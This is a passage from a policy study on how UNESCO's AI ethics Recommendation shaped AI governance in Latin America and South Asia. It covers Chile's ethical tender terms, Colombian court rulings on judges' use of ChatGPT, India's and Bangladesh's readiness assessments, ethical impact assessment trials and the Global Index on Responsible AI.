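Chile has done more on both than most countries in the region, largely through a project called Algoritmos Éticos ("ethical algorithms"). The Universidad Adolfo Ibáñez, a private university in Santiago, runs it with money from the innovation arm of the Inter-American Development Bank and Chile's national research agency. The project has worked with nine public and private organisations on guides, tools, rules and trials. With the state purchasing agency, ChileCompra, it developed model tender terms that require suppliers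 to address issues such as bias and personal data before they win a contract.

The university also worked with the Transparency Council, which oversees Chile's freedom of information law. In August 2024 the council published recommendations, also soft law, on what public bodies should disclose about automated systems that affect people.

UNESCO's part in this was small. The project was under way before the readiness assessment, and the policy lists it among the steps Chile had taken since 2021. UNESCO more plausibly influenced the updated policy's promise to "implement ethical and transparency requirements" in public purchasing, because participants in the assessment had discussed using purchasing rules for this purpose. Even there, the assessment mostly gave official backing to something Chileans were already doing.

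A national policy can still help a purchasing officer who wants to ask a supplier awkward questions. But the people who wrote those questions were at a university, with a development bank's grant and organisations willing to try the questions out, whereas UNESCO's assessment ended with a report.

### A Colombian judge and ChatGPT

Colombia's courts are the region's best candidate for changed practice, and the process began with a judge rather than a national strategy. In January 2023 Juan Manuel Padilla, a labour judge in Cartagena, heard an appeal over whether a health insurer should waive fees for an autistic boy's treatment. He asked ChatGPT questions, such as whether autistic children were exempt from paying for therapy, and included its answers in his ruling in the boy's favour.

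The Constitutional Court ruled on the case in August 2024, in judgment T-323. It found that Padilla had not let ChatGPT do the judging and so had not violated the right to due process. He had based his decision on the law and earlier rulings and used ChatGPT only in addition to them. But the court warned that such systems invent facts, reproduce biases and cannot replace a judge's reasoning.

The court then set out criteria for any judge who uses generative AI. Judges should disclose that they used it and where its output appears, check what it produces, protect personal data, and make the decision themselves. The court also ordered the council that administers the judiciary to issue guidelines, which it did in December 2024.

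This looks like an independent decision, prompted by a domestic problem. The guidelines followed an order from the country's highest constitutional court, and a party who suspects that a judge has delegated a decision to a chatbot can challenge the ruling for violating due process.

#### How much came from UNESCO?

UNESCO has a separate programme that had trained judges on human rights for years before AI became a concern. It published a toolkit on AI and the rule of law in 2023. It surveyed judges, prosecutors and lawyers in 96 countries and found that 44 percent had used AI tools for their work, but only 9 percent had received training or guidelines from their organisation. It released draft guidelines for courts in August 2024, the same month as the Colombian ruling, and a final version in December 2025.

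The final guidelines therefore came too late to influence either the court or the council. The court did discuss the Recommendation and other international texts when it developed its criteria, several of which resemble UNESCO's principles on transparency, privacy and human oversight. The council had more opportunity to use UNESCO's work because the draft guidelines for courts were public while the council was writing its rules.

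But the court's authority to issue orders came from the Colombian constitution. Even if UNESCO had never written about AI, the court would have had to decide Padilla's case, and a court concerned with due process would probably still have asked judges to disclose and check their use of ChatGPT. UNESCO's texts made it easier for the court to list what responsible use involves and to show that other countries agreed.

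Colombia's experience also influenced UNESCO's guidance. Juan David Gutiérrez, a professor at the Universidad de los Andes who had written about the Padilla case, drafted UNESCO's guidelines for courts. Judges in other countries who now follow the guidelines are learning partly from what happened in Colombia.

#### Do Colombian judges comply?

There is little evidence on whether judges follow the disclosure rule, because searching published rulings for statements about AI finds only the judges who do. If a judge pastes in a chatbot's paragraph without saying so, researchers can detect it only when the text contains an obvious mistake, such as an invented precedent. Padilla's use of AI is known only because he disclosed it, before any rule required him to.

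A rise in disclosures after December 2024 could therefore mean that more judges were following the rules, that more were using AI, or both. To tell these apart, researchers would need anonymous surveys of judges or access to the courts' computer records. Correcha Ángel and Morales Rueda (2026) argue more generally that AI is spreading through Colombia's public sector faster than rules are, including in the courts, financial supervision and subsidy management.

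Colombia's courts have reached the third level, with binding criteria on how judges may use AI. Some courtrooms may also have reached the fifth level, but nobody has measured how many.

#### A citizen who asked for the code

Gutiérrez also brought a case that fits the theory about activists more closely. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Colombia's government offered citizens a health app called CoronApp. Gutiérrez asked for information about how it worked, including its source code, but the authorities refused to release the code. In 2025 the Constitutional Court ruled for him in judgment T-067 and recognised algorithmic transparency as part of the public's right to information.

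This is close to what Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui described for human rights treaties, except that the standard he enforced was the constitutional right of access to public information. International texts on AI ethics helped explain why algorithms should fall under that right, but they could not have forced an agency to release the code. In Kenya, the Katiba Institute likewise relied on a domestic law, the Data Protection Act.

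### Uruguay

UNESCO has presented Uruguay, along with Chile, as a global example, according to Índice Latam, which reported in 2024 that Uruguay's assessment was nearly finished. Like Chile, Uruguay started work on AI policy before UNESCO did. Its digital government agency, AGESIC, had published a strategy for AI in public administration by 2020.

Chile then relied mainly on one large AI bill, while Uruguay's parliament added a short article to a budget law in November 2023 requiring AGESIC to prepare a national strategy on data and AI. AGESIC already had staff, money and years of experience with government computer systems, so Uruguay did not have to wait for a new body. The strategy followed in 2024, while Uruguay was also undergoing the readiness assessment, so it is difficult to separate UNESCO's advice from the agency's own plans.

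Uruguay's approach looks less impressive, but a new government can't undo it by replacing a single bill. People also already have some protection under the 2008 data protection law, which lets them challenge decisions with significant effects that are based only on automated processing of data about their personality or behaviour.

A weakness of this arrangement is that the data protection authority is part of AGESIC, which also promotes AI in government. An official at the authority who wants to stop a ministry's AI project may have to criticise colleagues who helped to design it. Uruguay could separate the authority from AGESIC to provide more of the independent oversight that UNESCO's Recommendation calls for.

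Uruguay's parliament approved a facial recognition database for the interior ministry in the 2020 budget law. Digital rights groups criticised it on privacy grounds, but the database went ahead. A year after this criticism, UNESCO's members voted against mass surveillance in paragraph 26 of their AI ethics recommendation. The paragraph gives these groups another text to quote, though they had recognised the problem without it.

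### El Salvador

El Salvador presented its readiness assessment in 2026, together with its new National Artificial Intelligence Agency, ANIA. The country has gone further than Chile or Uruguay in having both an AI law and an agency devoted to AI. The law, passed in 2025, is mainly meant to attract developers and investors, and ANIA's job includes promoting the technology. Like Rwanda's centre, a working agency of this kind doesn't bring its country to the fourth level for ethical oversight.

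UNESCO's assessment of El Salvador found a strong legal framework, including laws on data protection and cybersecurity, according to Digital Watch's *UNESCO assessment supports ethical AI roadmap in El Salvador*. It also describes AI already used in digital health diagnostics, automated legal processes and the digitisation of government records. A national AI strategy for 2026 has priorities such as fairer access to technology and more students in science and engineering.

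El Salvador, unlike Cambodia, therefore has plenty of practice to examine. In December 2025 the government announced that it would bring Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to more than a million pupils in public schools. Under the Recommendation, governments should assess the ethical impact of systems like this. If officials published such an assessment and changed the programme because of it, that would be good evidence that UNESCO's guidance had reached the fifth level.

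Digital Watch's summary omits the state of emergency under which El Salvador's government has ruled since March 2022. It suspends some constitutional rights, and security forces have detained more than 80,000 people since it began. UNESCO's questionnaire has no questions about mass surveillance, so a country can do well on laws and infrastructure without anyone examining how its police use data. The full assessment may also contain criticism that the summary leaves out.

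Salvadorans also have fewer ways to use the guidance than Colombians do. In 2021 the president's allies in the legislature replaced the judges of the Supreme Court's constitutional chamber. A 2025 law taxes many organisations' foreign funding at 30 percent, and Cristosal, one of the country's best-known human rights groups, moved its staff abroad that July. Salvadoran groups can still quote paragraph 26, but they would struggle to find an independent court to hear the case.

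## What happened in South Asia?

India's government and UNESCO launched a readiness assessment of the country on 16 February 2026, at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi. The government had published its AI governance guidelines three months earlier. Bangladesh launched its assessment first, in November 2025, and then released a new draft AI policy for comment. The order matters because an assessment can influence only decisions that the government has not yet made.

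### India's readiness assessment

UNESCO produced the report with the IndiaAI Mission, the government's main AI programme. The law firm Ikigai Law was the implementing partner, and the McGovern Foundation supported the project. According to UNESCO (2026), the work took 18 months and included five consultations in Delhi, Bengaluru, Hyderabad and Guwahati. More than 600 people from government, start-ups, universities and civil society took part.

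That is twice as many as attended Chile's workshops, though India has more than seventy times as many people. Apart from Guwahati, in the north-east, the cities are the capital and two centres of the software industry. Yet the assessment found, Outlook Business reports, that smaller cities are less aware of AI and have benefited less from government computing schemes. UNESCO therefore probably heard least from people in the places that are furthest behind.

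Some of the headline figures measure the size of India's AI industry. The country has 16 percent of the world's AI talent, and applicants have filed more than 86,000 AI patents since 2010. These figures indicate technical capacity but do not measure how carefully anyone uses AI.

Telecomlive's *UNESCO flags inclusion, governance gaps in India’s AI readiness* reports that people UNESCO consulted supported the Indian government's reliance on broad principles, but wanted a clearer review of where existing laws fall short and better coordination between the central government and the states. UNESCO also warned that AI could widen inequality, particularly in the informal sector, where people work without contracts or social insurance. It recommended better protection for rural workers, especially women, and regular compulsory AI training for public servants.

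Unlike its report on Cambodia, UNESCO's report on India assigns responsibilities to particular institutions, so an evaluator can ask each one what it has done.

### What had India already decided?

Indian officials were writing AI principles before UNESCO's members voted on the Recommendation. NITI Aayog, the government's policy think tank, published principles for responsible AI in 2021 and a report on facial recognition in 2022. The law firm Fox Mandal lists both among the foundations of Indian policy. In November 2023 the electronics ministry, MeitY, set up a subcommittee to find gaps in existing rules and propose a framework, according to the Centre for Internet & Society, an Indian research organisation.

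The subcommittee published a draft on 6 January 2025 that drew largely on the OECD's AI Principles, according to Mondaq. Ten days later, UNESCO held two days of consultations in Bengaluru, according to Adda247's *UNESCO and MeitY Partner on AI Readiness Assessment in India*. The link between the two processes was apparently unclear to some members of parliament. In February, two members of the upper house asked the ministry what UNESCO's consultations were for, in a question entitled *Collaboration with UNESCO on AI Readiness Assessment Methodology* (2025).

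MeitY received more than 2,500 submissions on the draft and appointed a new committee in July 2025 to review them. The committee's final text, the *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025), does not mention UNESCO. The guidelines take their seven principles from a report on AI in finance that another committee had written for the Reserve Bank of India, the central bank.

Most of the Indian committee's seven principles, such as fairness, accountability and putting people first, would fit into almost any international text. One that would not is "Innovation over Restraint", which means that responsible innovation should take priority over caution, all other things being equal. By contrast, UNESCO's first principle is proportionality, under which nobody should use AI beyond what a legitimate aim requires. The committee openly stated its own priority, which is closer to localisation in Acharya's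 sense than copying UNESCO's list would have been.

According to LexisNexis, the final guidelines dropped much of the OECD and NITI Aayog work that the draft had relied on. The committee's chair, Balaraman Ravindran, said the committee did not want people to see the text as "something that throttles AI adoption". But the glossary still defines an AI system in the OECD's exact words, without crediting it, and the committee also used the OECD's definition of an AI incident. The guidelines mention human rights only once, in that second definition, although human rights and dignity are the first of UNESCO's four values.

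UNESCO could have influenced the guidelines without being cited in them. Its partner, the IndiaAI Mission, supplied several members of the drafting committee, including the lead writer, and the consultations took place during the drafting. Comparing UNESCO's eight recommendations with the earlier guidelines shows how much they share.

| UNESCO's recommendation, February 2026 | Was it in the guidelines of November 2025? |
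|---|---|
| Review risks and laws on the basis of evidence | Yes, as an "urgent need" |
| Help developers and deployers apply ethical principles | Yes, through voluntary codes and guidance on existing laws |
| Coordinate AI governance between the centre and the states | Barely |
| Use the AIKosh platform to share more good data | Yes |
| Build public trust through governance, procurement and awareness | Partly, through training for officials and publicity campaigns |
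| Prepare workers and protect them during the transition | Partly, mostly through training |
| Consider the environment when planning AI infrastructure | Only as a general principle |
| Make the AI workforce and research more diverse | No |

The legal review is the most important item on both lists, and the idea clearly came from India, since MeitY had asked its subcommittee to look for legal gaps about nine months before UNESCO's assessment began. UNESCO may still have strengthened the case for a review.

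UNESCO's main additions concern the environment, the make-up of the workforce and the states. The states matter most for the use of AI in government, because they run the police, public hospitals and many welfare schemes. The guidelines proposed an AI Governance Group to coordinate policy, with members from central ministries, regulators and advisory bodies, but none from the states.

### What has India done since the assessment?

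Most of the visible activity concerns the law. By April 2026 the government had formed an AI Governance and Economic Group, similar in name and role to the one the guidelines had proposed. *Govt body plans legal framework for AI companies* (Aryan, 2026) reports that the group planned to argue for a single legal framework for AI companies, including chatbot developers. This was a change of direction, since the guidelines had concluded that India did not yet need a separate AI law.

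The electronics minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, then promised a consultation paper on regulation within a month, according to IANS's *Govt coming out with paper on AI regulations next month* (2026), published on 8 October. Two weeks later he said that the risks of AI now warranted a law, as EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026) reports. But the paper has been delayed, and the ministry cited developments in advanced AI models as the reason, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026), published on 6 December.

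Vaishnaw gave safety, deepfakes and cyber attacks as his reasons for changing his mind, and Indian politicians could see these problems for themselves. He seems more likely to have decided independently than to have responded late to UNESCO's report, which had found support for the existing approach. A reader of the report could still count these developments as progress on its first recommendation.

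India already has one binding rule on a related subject. On 10 February 2026, six days before the UNESCO launch, MeitY amended its rules for online platforms to require labels on realistic AI-generated audio, images and video. The Recommendation also asks for transparency about AI, but domestic concern is enough to explain the rule, since the Indian guidelines had already called deepfakes a "growing menace". The rule puts India at the third level of adoption for labelling, while its general AI principles remain at the second.

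India's existing regulators go further in some industries. The guidelines list rules for banks, stock markets, insurers and telecoms that can apply to AI. For example, organisations must report cybersecurity incidents, including those that affect AI systems, to the national response team within six hours. Texts on AI ethics had little influence on most of these duties, which depend on regulators with staff and legal powers.

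### A ration card in Telangana

The southern state of Telangana is a test of whether these texts cover the government's own use of automated systems. Its Samagra Vedika system links records from about 30 government databases to build household profiles. Officials have used it to find people who receive subsidised food but appear too well off to qualify.

Tapasya, Kumar Sambhav and Divij Joshi investigated the system for Al Jazeera in *How an algorithm denied food to thousands of poor in India's Telangana* (2024). They describe Bismillah Bee, a widow in Hyderabad whose family had lost its ration card. The software had matched her husband, a rickshaw puller named Syed Ali, with a car owner named Syed Hyder Ali. Her case resembles that of the invented widow in Marovia, except that the benefit was food.

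Telangana cancelled more than 1.8 million ration cards between 2014 and 2019, though the software may not have caused every cancellation. In April 2022, after an activist brought a case, India's Supreme Court ordered the state to verify the cancellations in the field. By July, officials had reviewed about 206,000 applications and found that around 7.5 percent of the applicants were eligible. That rate does not apply to all 1.8 million cards, because people who thought they qualified were more likely to apply for a review.

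India had endorsed the Recommendation five months before the court's order. Under the principle of transparency, Bee should have been able to get the reasons for the decision and reach an official who could correct it. But the endorsement created no office in Telangana where she could do either. A court provided the remedy, as in Kenya and Colombia.

India's 2025 guidelines would help only a little more. They recommend that organisations using AI set up accessible complaints procedures, which is what Bee needed. However, their practical advice is for industry and regulators, with no section for government departments that use AI on the public. Their list of harms that existing laws can address includes deepfakes, misleading advertisements and biased hiring, but not the wrongful loss of a benefit.

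India's data protection act of 2023 requires organisations to use accurate data when they make decisions about people, but it gives people no general right to an explanation or human review of an automated decision. UNESCO's advice on procurement and coordination with the states is relevant here. Bee would probably have kept her card if the state had been required to show, before buying such a system, that it could detect false matches, and to check each case in person before cancelling a card. The assessment has not led to any such rule so far.

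### Bangladesh's assessment

Bangladesh had an AI strategy from 2020 and was working on a broader policy in 2024. The draft proposed an independent National Artificial Intelligence Center of Excellence to coordinate AI projects and evaluate their social, economic and environmental effects, according to The Daily Star. That August, mass protests drove the prime minister, Sheikh Hasina, from office. An interim government under the economist Muhammad Yunus took over and later had a new policy drafted.

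UNESCO's assessment continued under the interim government. A draft existed by April 2025, and the government launched the final report in Dhaka on 20 November with UNESCO and the UN Development Programme. BSS's *First national AI readiness assessment report unveiled* (2025) lists the main gaps:

- unreliable internet and electricity outside Dhaka
- a long-standing divide between towns and the countryside
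- little high-performance computing
- too few specialists in data protection, cybersecurity and AI

UNESCO's representative in Bangladesh, Susan Vize, also called for better datasets in Bangla and for small ethnic communities. UNESCO had found a similar gap in Senegal, where some AI tools worked poorly in local languages.

Jahangir, who teaches at North South University in Dhaka and belongs to UNESCO's Experts without Borders network, gives a bleaker account of the same assessment in *How ready is Bangladesh for the era of AI?* He writes that personal data had repeatedly leaked from the national identity, health and education systems, and that the assessment found no institution that had meaningfully changed its procedures, staffing or oversight in response. If he is right, the assessment looked at how institutions behaved as well as at laws and infrastructure.

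BSS, the state news agency, reports high public confidence in the government's digital services, while Jahangir reports declining trust. Both could be true if trust is high but falling.

### A policy that keeps almost arriving

The assessment came at a better time in Bangladesh than in India. At its launch, Shish Haider Chowdhury, the senior official in the government's technology division, said the assessment was important for finalising the national AI policy. The government then published a draft policy for 2026–2030. SOAS, a London university, reports that one of its doctoral scholars, Nazam Laila, co-wrote and edited it with leading national experts.

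Bangladesh's draft contains firmer commitments than India's guidelines. It would sort AI systems into four levels of risk and require algorithmic impact assessments for the high-risk ones, a proposal close to paragraph 53 of the Recommendation. According to Policy Magazine's *Bangladesh’s AI Moment*, it would also commit the country to ratify the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, a binding treaty on AI and human rights. India's government has made no similar promise.

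The bans are the best evidence of UNESCO's influence on the wording, though accounts of them differ. Policy Magazine and DigiBanglaTech's *Draft National AI Policy Released for Public Review and Feedback* both report bans on social scoring and mass surveillance, the same two practices named in paragraph 26 of UNESCO's Recommendation. The EU's AI Act, the likely model for the levels of risk, bans social scoring but has no general ban on mass surveillance. However, The Daily Star's *Draft AI policy targets innovation, better public services* describes the second ban as covering only "indiscriminate biometric surveillance". That wording would be closer to the EU's rules and much narrower, since officials could comply with it and still use AI to search everybody's phone records.

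The financial commitments are less impressive. An AI Innovation Fund would provide 2 to 2.5 billion taka (roughly $16–20 million) by 2030 for research, development and commercialisation. The government would also buy processors for agencies and researchers to share. The fund's stated purposes do not include hiring people to review impact assessments or enforce the bans.

An election then delayed the policy. In late December 2025 Chowdhury said that people would "definitely get it before the election" (DigiBanglaTech, *National AI Policy to Be Finalized Ahead of Election*, 2025). On 4 February he told a conference in Kuwait that he hoped to have it in place that month (Hossain, *Bangladesh pledges maiden AI policy at DCO General Assembly in Kuwait*, 2026). On 12 February voters elected a government led by Tarique Rahman.

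In July the new minister responsible for technology, Faqir Mahbub Anam, said at a conference in Shanghai that Bangladesh was still preparing a policy. The Financial Express (2026) reports that the government was also overhauling its digital laws. The government has not adopted the draft that expressed the ethical aims most clearly, though it has not rejected those aims.

The interim government's methods may also have made its work easier for a later government to reopen. It could issue laws only as ordinances, which lapse in Bangladesh unless parliament approves them soon after it meets. The draft AI policy relied on a 2025 data management ordinance for sharing data between agencies. The Global Network Initiative's *GNI Statement on Digital Policy Reforms in Bangladesh* criticises another ordinance, on telecommunications. The government gave the public ten days to comment on that ordinance,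 then revised it without further consultation. Chile's first AI policy survived a change of government partly because many people had helped write it. Bangladesh's draft followed a wide UNESCO consultation, but that consultation was about diagnosing the country's problems rather than writing the policy.

Bangladesh has meanwhile been more active abroad. It decided to become an observer at the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, a new body that China proposed, according to BSS's *Bangladesh joins global AI body as WAICO observer* (2026). The Bangladeshi news site bdnews24.com (2026) reports that in October the UN Human Rights Council adopted a resolution on AI that Bangladesh had led. A few capable diplomats can achieve this, but a national system of impact assessment needs trained people in many offices. Experts quoted in Naya Diganta's *দেশ বদলাবে নাকি বাড়াবে নতুন ঝুঁকি*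 in July said that Bangladesh severely lacked the institutions and trained staff to carry out an AI policy.

*Governing AI-enabled service delivery in Bangladesh*, a report published by McGill University in Canada, describes the 2026–2030 draft as part of the clearest official recognition so far of what rapid digitalisation requires of Bangladesh. Like Faveri and Bhasin, it warns that governments can use ethical language to gain credibility.

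### Pakistan, Nepal and Sri Lanka

Pakistan's cabinet approved a national AI policy in July 2025, two years after the government published a draft. The policy provides for an AI Council to oversee its implementation and a National AI Fund, which would receive at least 30 percent of the research money held by Ignite, a state technology fund. This is a more definite source of money than most strategies have, but it is mainly for innovation, and the policy's best-known target is to train a million people in AI by 2030. When the cabinet approved the policy, Pakistan still had no general data protection law, so its citizens lacked even the legal protection that Kenyans had used in court.

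Nepal followed in August 2025 with a policy that provided for a National AI Centre and a regulatory council led by the communications minister. The government that approved the policy fell within a month. A council led by a minister has the authority to bring ministries together but would be poorly placed to criticise the government's own systems.

Sri Lanka started earlier. A committee appointed by President Ranil Wickremesinghe drafted an AI strategy in 2024, and the government promised money for AI in that year's budget. Here too, the government changed before the strategy could be applied. Wickremesinghe lost the presidential election in September, and his successor, Anura Kumara Dissanayake, created a new ministry for the digital economy.

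Sri Lanka's strongest safeguard is in its data protection act of 2022, which lets people ask for a review of some decisions made solely by automated means, a right that India's act lacks. But the government revoked the March 2025 start date for the act's main duties, and parliament amended the law that October. As in Chile, legislators approved the right before public bodies and companies were ready to honour it.

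### What a large state can do with the guidance

Bangladesh's draft is closer in wording to the Recommendation than India's guidelines are, but India has gone further in making and applying rules for AI. India has sector regulators with staff, an AI Safety Institute to advise them, and enough lawyers and engineers for several committees. Its government could hold a UNESCO consultation while separately writing different principles. Bangladesh's government had fewer alternatives, so it relied more on the assessment when writing its policy.

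India also has its own guidance to promote. The drafting committee thought India's approach could benefit other countries in the Global South, and more than 80 countries endorsed a declaration on AI at the summit where UNESCO launched its report. India is helping to pay for Sri Lanka's digital identity system. Bangladesh's more obvious opportunity is to adapt technology that others have built. The World Bank commends Bangladesh for this strategy, according to MEA Tech Watch's *World Bank*. The strategy makes foreign suppliers' cooperation both more important to Bangladesh and harder for it to demand.

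Market size affects what happens when a government turns guidance into an order. Large platforms have strong reasons to follow India's labelling rule because they have hundreds of millions of users there. Nepal is a much smaller market, and when its government told social media companies in 2025 to register with it, most of the largest did not. On 4 September it blocked 26 platforms, including Facebook and YouTube. Young people already angry about corruption protested, police killed protesters, and the prime minister had resigned by 9 September.

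## Has the use of AI in public services changed?

Courts in Kenya, Colombia and India have made public bodies change how they handled particular systems or deal with the consequences. These cases depended on somebody suing, and a country where few people can sue may have just as many bad systems. To judge practice more widely, researchers would need to know which AI systems each government runs and which systems have been assessed, changed, rejected or withdrawn, but few governments publish this information. The available evidence comes from trials of UNESCO's assessment tool, surveys of officials, and an index based on signs of whether governments have carried out their policies.

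Public bodies use more AI than they did in 2021, but this alone does not bring a country to the fifth level of adoption. A ministry that buys its first chatbot without assessing it has changed its practice but is no closer to following the Recommendation.

### How an ethical impact assessment works

In the Recommendation, UNESCO promised governments a method for assessing a single AI system. Its *Ethical Impact Assessment* (2023) provides that method as a long questionnaire. The questionnaire is mainly for officials who buy AI, because purchasing is one of the main ways algorithms enter sensitive public services. Companies and ministries that build their own systems can also use it.

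Officials should start before they invite bids. They describe the system and the problem they want it to solve, and record whether people will be able to opt out of its decisions, challenge them or have them reversed. They then answer screening questions such as these:

- Have they considered ways to reach the same goal without an algorithm, and if so, why do they prefer AI?
- Is the system meant for social scoring or mass surveillance, and could somebody else adapt it for either?
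- Will its effects be irreversible or hard to reverse?
- Could it affect fundamental rights, such as the right to a fair trial?

The question about social scoring and mass surveillance fills a gap in the readiness assessment, but officials answer it about their own project.

The rest of the questionnaire goes through UNESCO's principles. Under fairness, for example, officials have to say whether anyone has tested the system with different groups, and whether it was less accurate for some of them. For each principle, they also list possible benefits and harms. They rate each harm by how serious and likely it is, whom it would affect, and how easy it would be to fix.

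The most useful part may be a box at the end of each table of harms, where officials write down which extreme cases "would warrant immediate stopping of the AI system", which cases would call for an investigation, and how long it would take to compensate people or correct the mistake. If Telangana's officials had written in advance that they would stop cancelling ration cards if more than one match in a hundred was false, the activist who went to court could have held them to that limit.

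#### When officials should use it

UNESCO expects officials to return to the questionnaire several times. Before the tender, they can usually describe the project and answer the screening questions themselves. During the tender, they can send many of the other questions to the bidders, consider the answers when choosing a supplier, and write the resulting promises into the contract. Once the system is running, they should revisit their answers regularly.

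A supplier has more reason to answer awkward questions before it wins a contract. Marovia's ministry of social affairs has been using its supplier's software since 2023. It could still send the questionnaire, but the supplier could reply that the scoring formula is a trade secret. The ministry would then have to accept this or find another way to pay poor households next month.

UNESCO leaves many decisions to the buyers, including who answers each question, how much detail to give and how many outsiders to consult. It encourages public bodies to publish the completed questionnaire but does not require them to. A bad answer has no legal consequences unless national law provides for them. In paragraph 53 of the Recommendation, UNESCO therefore asks governments for a regulation as well as a questionnaire.

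### Has an assessment altered or stopped a system?

The best-described trials took place in Latin America. UNESCO ran them with GobLab, a unit of the Universidad Adolfo Ibáñez that also works on Chile's ethical tender terms. Apolitical's *Piloting UNESCO's Ethical Impact Assessment for public sector AI*, a case study on a website for public servants, describes seven organisations that took part:

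- The city government of Bogotá assessed Chatico, a chatbot that answers residents' questions about city services.
- Five Peruvian public bodies assessed systems used in farming, energy regulation, environmental certification and education.
- Excelsis, a private company in Paraguay, assessed a chatbot it uses for company data.

Each team typically needed one or two half-day sessions. Participants said they examined things they had not looked at before, and several called the experience transformative. In Bogotá, the assessment raised questions about how the city managed residents' data and whether its governance arrangements for the chatbot were sufficient.

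It is unclear what Bogotá did about these questions. Apolitical considers the findings specific enough to act on, but notes that "the published record does not detail what changes followed". Its case study, a secondary account written with help from AI, names no system that anyone altered or withdrew. The clearest result concerns the questionnaire itself, which UNESCO says it is revising using the teams' requests for plainer language, an online version and the option of completing only the relevant parts.

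The choice of systems also limits what the trials can show. A government can fix an embarrassing flaw in a city chatbot or a farming tool without giving up much. A finding that a police force's face-recognition system discriminates would be a harder test, because the police would have a reason to resist it.

Germany's development agency, GIZ, has based a separate method on the Recommendation. It tested the method on seven AI projects in six countries, according to IRCAI (2025), a research centre in Slovenia under UNESCO's auspices. Together, the Latin American and German trials covered 14 organisations or projects. The number of assessments is probably higher, since the European Commission's grant to UNESCO also pays for trials, but outsiders can't establish a reliable total because publication is optional.

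### When AI arrives before the rules

Governments can assess an AI system before buying it only if the rules are in place first. The UN Development Programme (UNDP) thinks that in many countries they have not been. Its study *Reading AI Readiness Backwards* (2026) draws on 26 national assessments that UNDP completed between 2024 and 2026, and ten more are under way. The completed assessments used UNDP's own diagnostic tool, the *Artificial Intelligence Landscape Assessment*, which is separate from UNESCO's readiness assessment.

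UNDP argues that readiness means something different once a country is already using AI. Software reaches public bodies through purchases, suppliers' platforms and programmes in fields such as health, often without a national decision to adopt AI. An assessor should therefore find out where AI is already in use, what risks and dependencies it has created, and what the country would need to steer it. In Marovia, the assessor would start with the scoring software, which the ministry installed a year before the government published its AI strategy and which UNESCO's readiness questionnaire could miss.

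The study covers the 26 countries whose governments had asked for help and that fitted UNDP's programmes. UNDP says they are not a representative sample, and it does not rank them or combine their scores. The study can therefore show recurring patterns, but not how common they are across the Global South. Its companion, UNDP's *Small States, Big Signals* (2026), uses workshops and visits to study eleven countries and territories in a similar way.

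Most governments in a survey of 60 economies reported using AI in some form, according to the World Bank's *How are governments using AI?* (September 2026). But 44 percent of the internal use they reported was by individual staff for occasional tasks, such as summarising a document. This was more common in lower-income countries, though about a third of governments in richer countries also described their use this way.

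UNESCO's method mostly does not cover such informal use, because it is designed for cases where somebody buys a system. There is no tender when a clerk pastes a citizen's complaint into a free chatbot. The World Bank warns about "shadow AI", which usually means AI that staff use without their employer's approval or knowledge.

Some poorer countries have also built AI into official procedures. Uganda's government has an AI assistant that answers questions about personnel, Burkina Faso has one that helps citizens navigate the law, and the Democratic Republic of Congo uses AI to help mark state examinations. The Congolese system is an obvious candidate for an ethical impact assessment, since a wrong mark could deprive a pupil of a university place and be hard to correct later.

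The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) describes failures in several African countries where governments used digital and AI-based systems to distribute social benefits without proper safeguards. People in remote areas lost access when there was no network, registration platforms defaulted to English, and officials left algorithmic errors uncorrected. The World Bank also considers algorithms that use mobile phone data "not yet a solution" for identifying poor people who need assistance, citing shortcomings in Bangladesh.

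Governments and researchers often do not know whether an AI system works, let alone whether it is fair. Only 0.2 percent of articles on AI in health care measured its effect on patients' health or on the quality or efficiency of care, according to the World Bank.

### The Global Index on Responsible AI

The Global Center on AI Governance, the South African think tank that led nine of UNESCO's readiness assessments, has made the broadest attempt to measure whether governments act on their AI policies. Its first *Global Index on Responsible AI* (2024) separately scored the frameworks a government had adopted, the actions it had taken, and the work of non-state actors such as campaign groups.

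The second edition appeared in July 2026 and covers 135 countries. It keeps civil society separate and adds a score for enabling conditions. Frameworks and government action are now grouped as AI policy, but researchers still record them separately. They look for a framework on a topic such as children's rights and note whether it is binding. They then look for evidence that the government has carried it out, such as an institution, a budget, a training programme, a monitoring system or a consultation.

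The Center's announcement, Global Center on AI Governance's *Artificial intelligence (AI) is Advancing Faster Than Governments Can Protect People*, compares two groups of countries:

| Measure | Global South | Global North |
|---|---|---|
| Average score out of 100 | 27 | 55 |
| Topics covered by frameworks, first edition | 2.5 | 8.2 |
| Topics covered by frameworks, second edition | 4.7 | 11.1 |
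| Share of frameworks that are not binding | 78% | 42% |

Governments in the Global South have nearly doubled the number of topics they cover, mostly with soft law of their own. Local researchers found evidence of implementation for 45 percent of active frameworks there, compared with 55 percent worldwide.

The gap is much wider for some topics than for others. In Africa, governments had carried out about 66 percent of their frameworks on labour and skills, but only 20 percent of those on ethics and sustainability, the area where they had written the most. (The numbers behind these percentages are probably small. The exact figure for ethics, 20.45 percent, is what 9 out of 44 would give.)

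A training course is easier to organise than an ethics review and leaves more traces, such as a website, photographs and a list of graduates. Part of the difference may therefore be that researchers could find courses more easily. But a gap this large is hard to explain that way alone, and it fits the evidence from Senegal and Nigeria that governments and donors prefer to spend money on skills and equipment.

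#### Rules for others

Public services were the weakest of the five areas the Global Center on AI Governance examined. Only about 24 of the 135 countries (18 percent) require public bodies to disclose the AI systems they use, while 58 percent have some kind of framework on AI transparency, so many governments evidently expect more openness from companies than from their own public bodies.

The Center also found credible evidence that governments in 35 countries had misused AI. In Africa, it documented uses that pose an unacceptable risk in Kenya, Ghana and Uganda. Kenya and Ghana are also among the six African countries that scored above the world average, so a government can do fairly well on policy while using AI in ways that the policy is supposed to prevent. Misuse in these two countries may have been documented partly because both have journalists and campaigners who can uncover it.

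A similar caution applies to Latin America, where Brazil scored 63 and Chile 62, ahead of the United States with 53. Chile had no general AI law when researchers collected the evidence, and its score probably reflects the many policies, guides and institutions described above. Its higher score is not evidence that Chileans are safer from faulty algorithms than Americans.

African civil society groups mostly raise awareness, train people and work together, while fewer hold governments to account. Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui's research suggests that this accountability work matters more for turning a promise into practice, but it needs lawyers and investigators, and it makes enemies. Only 36 countries in the index have working arrangements for involving civil society organisations in AI governance.

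### What suppliers report

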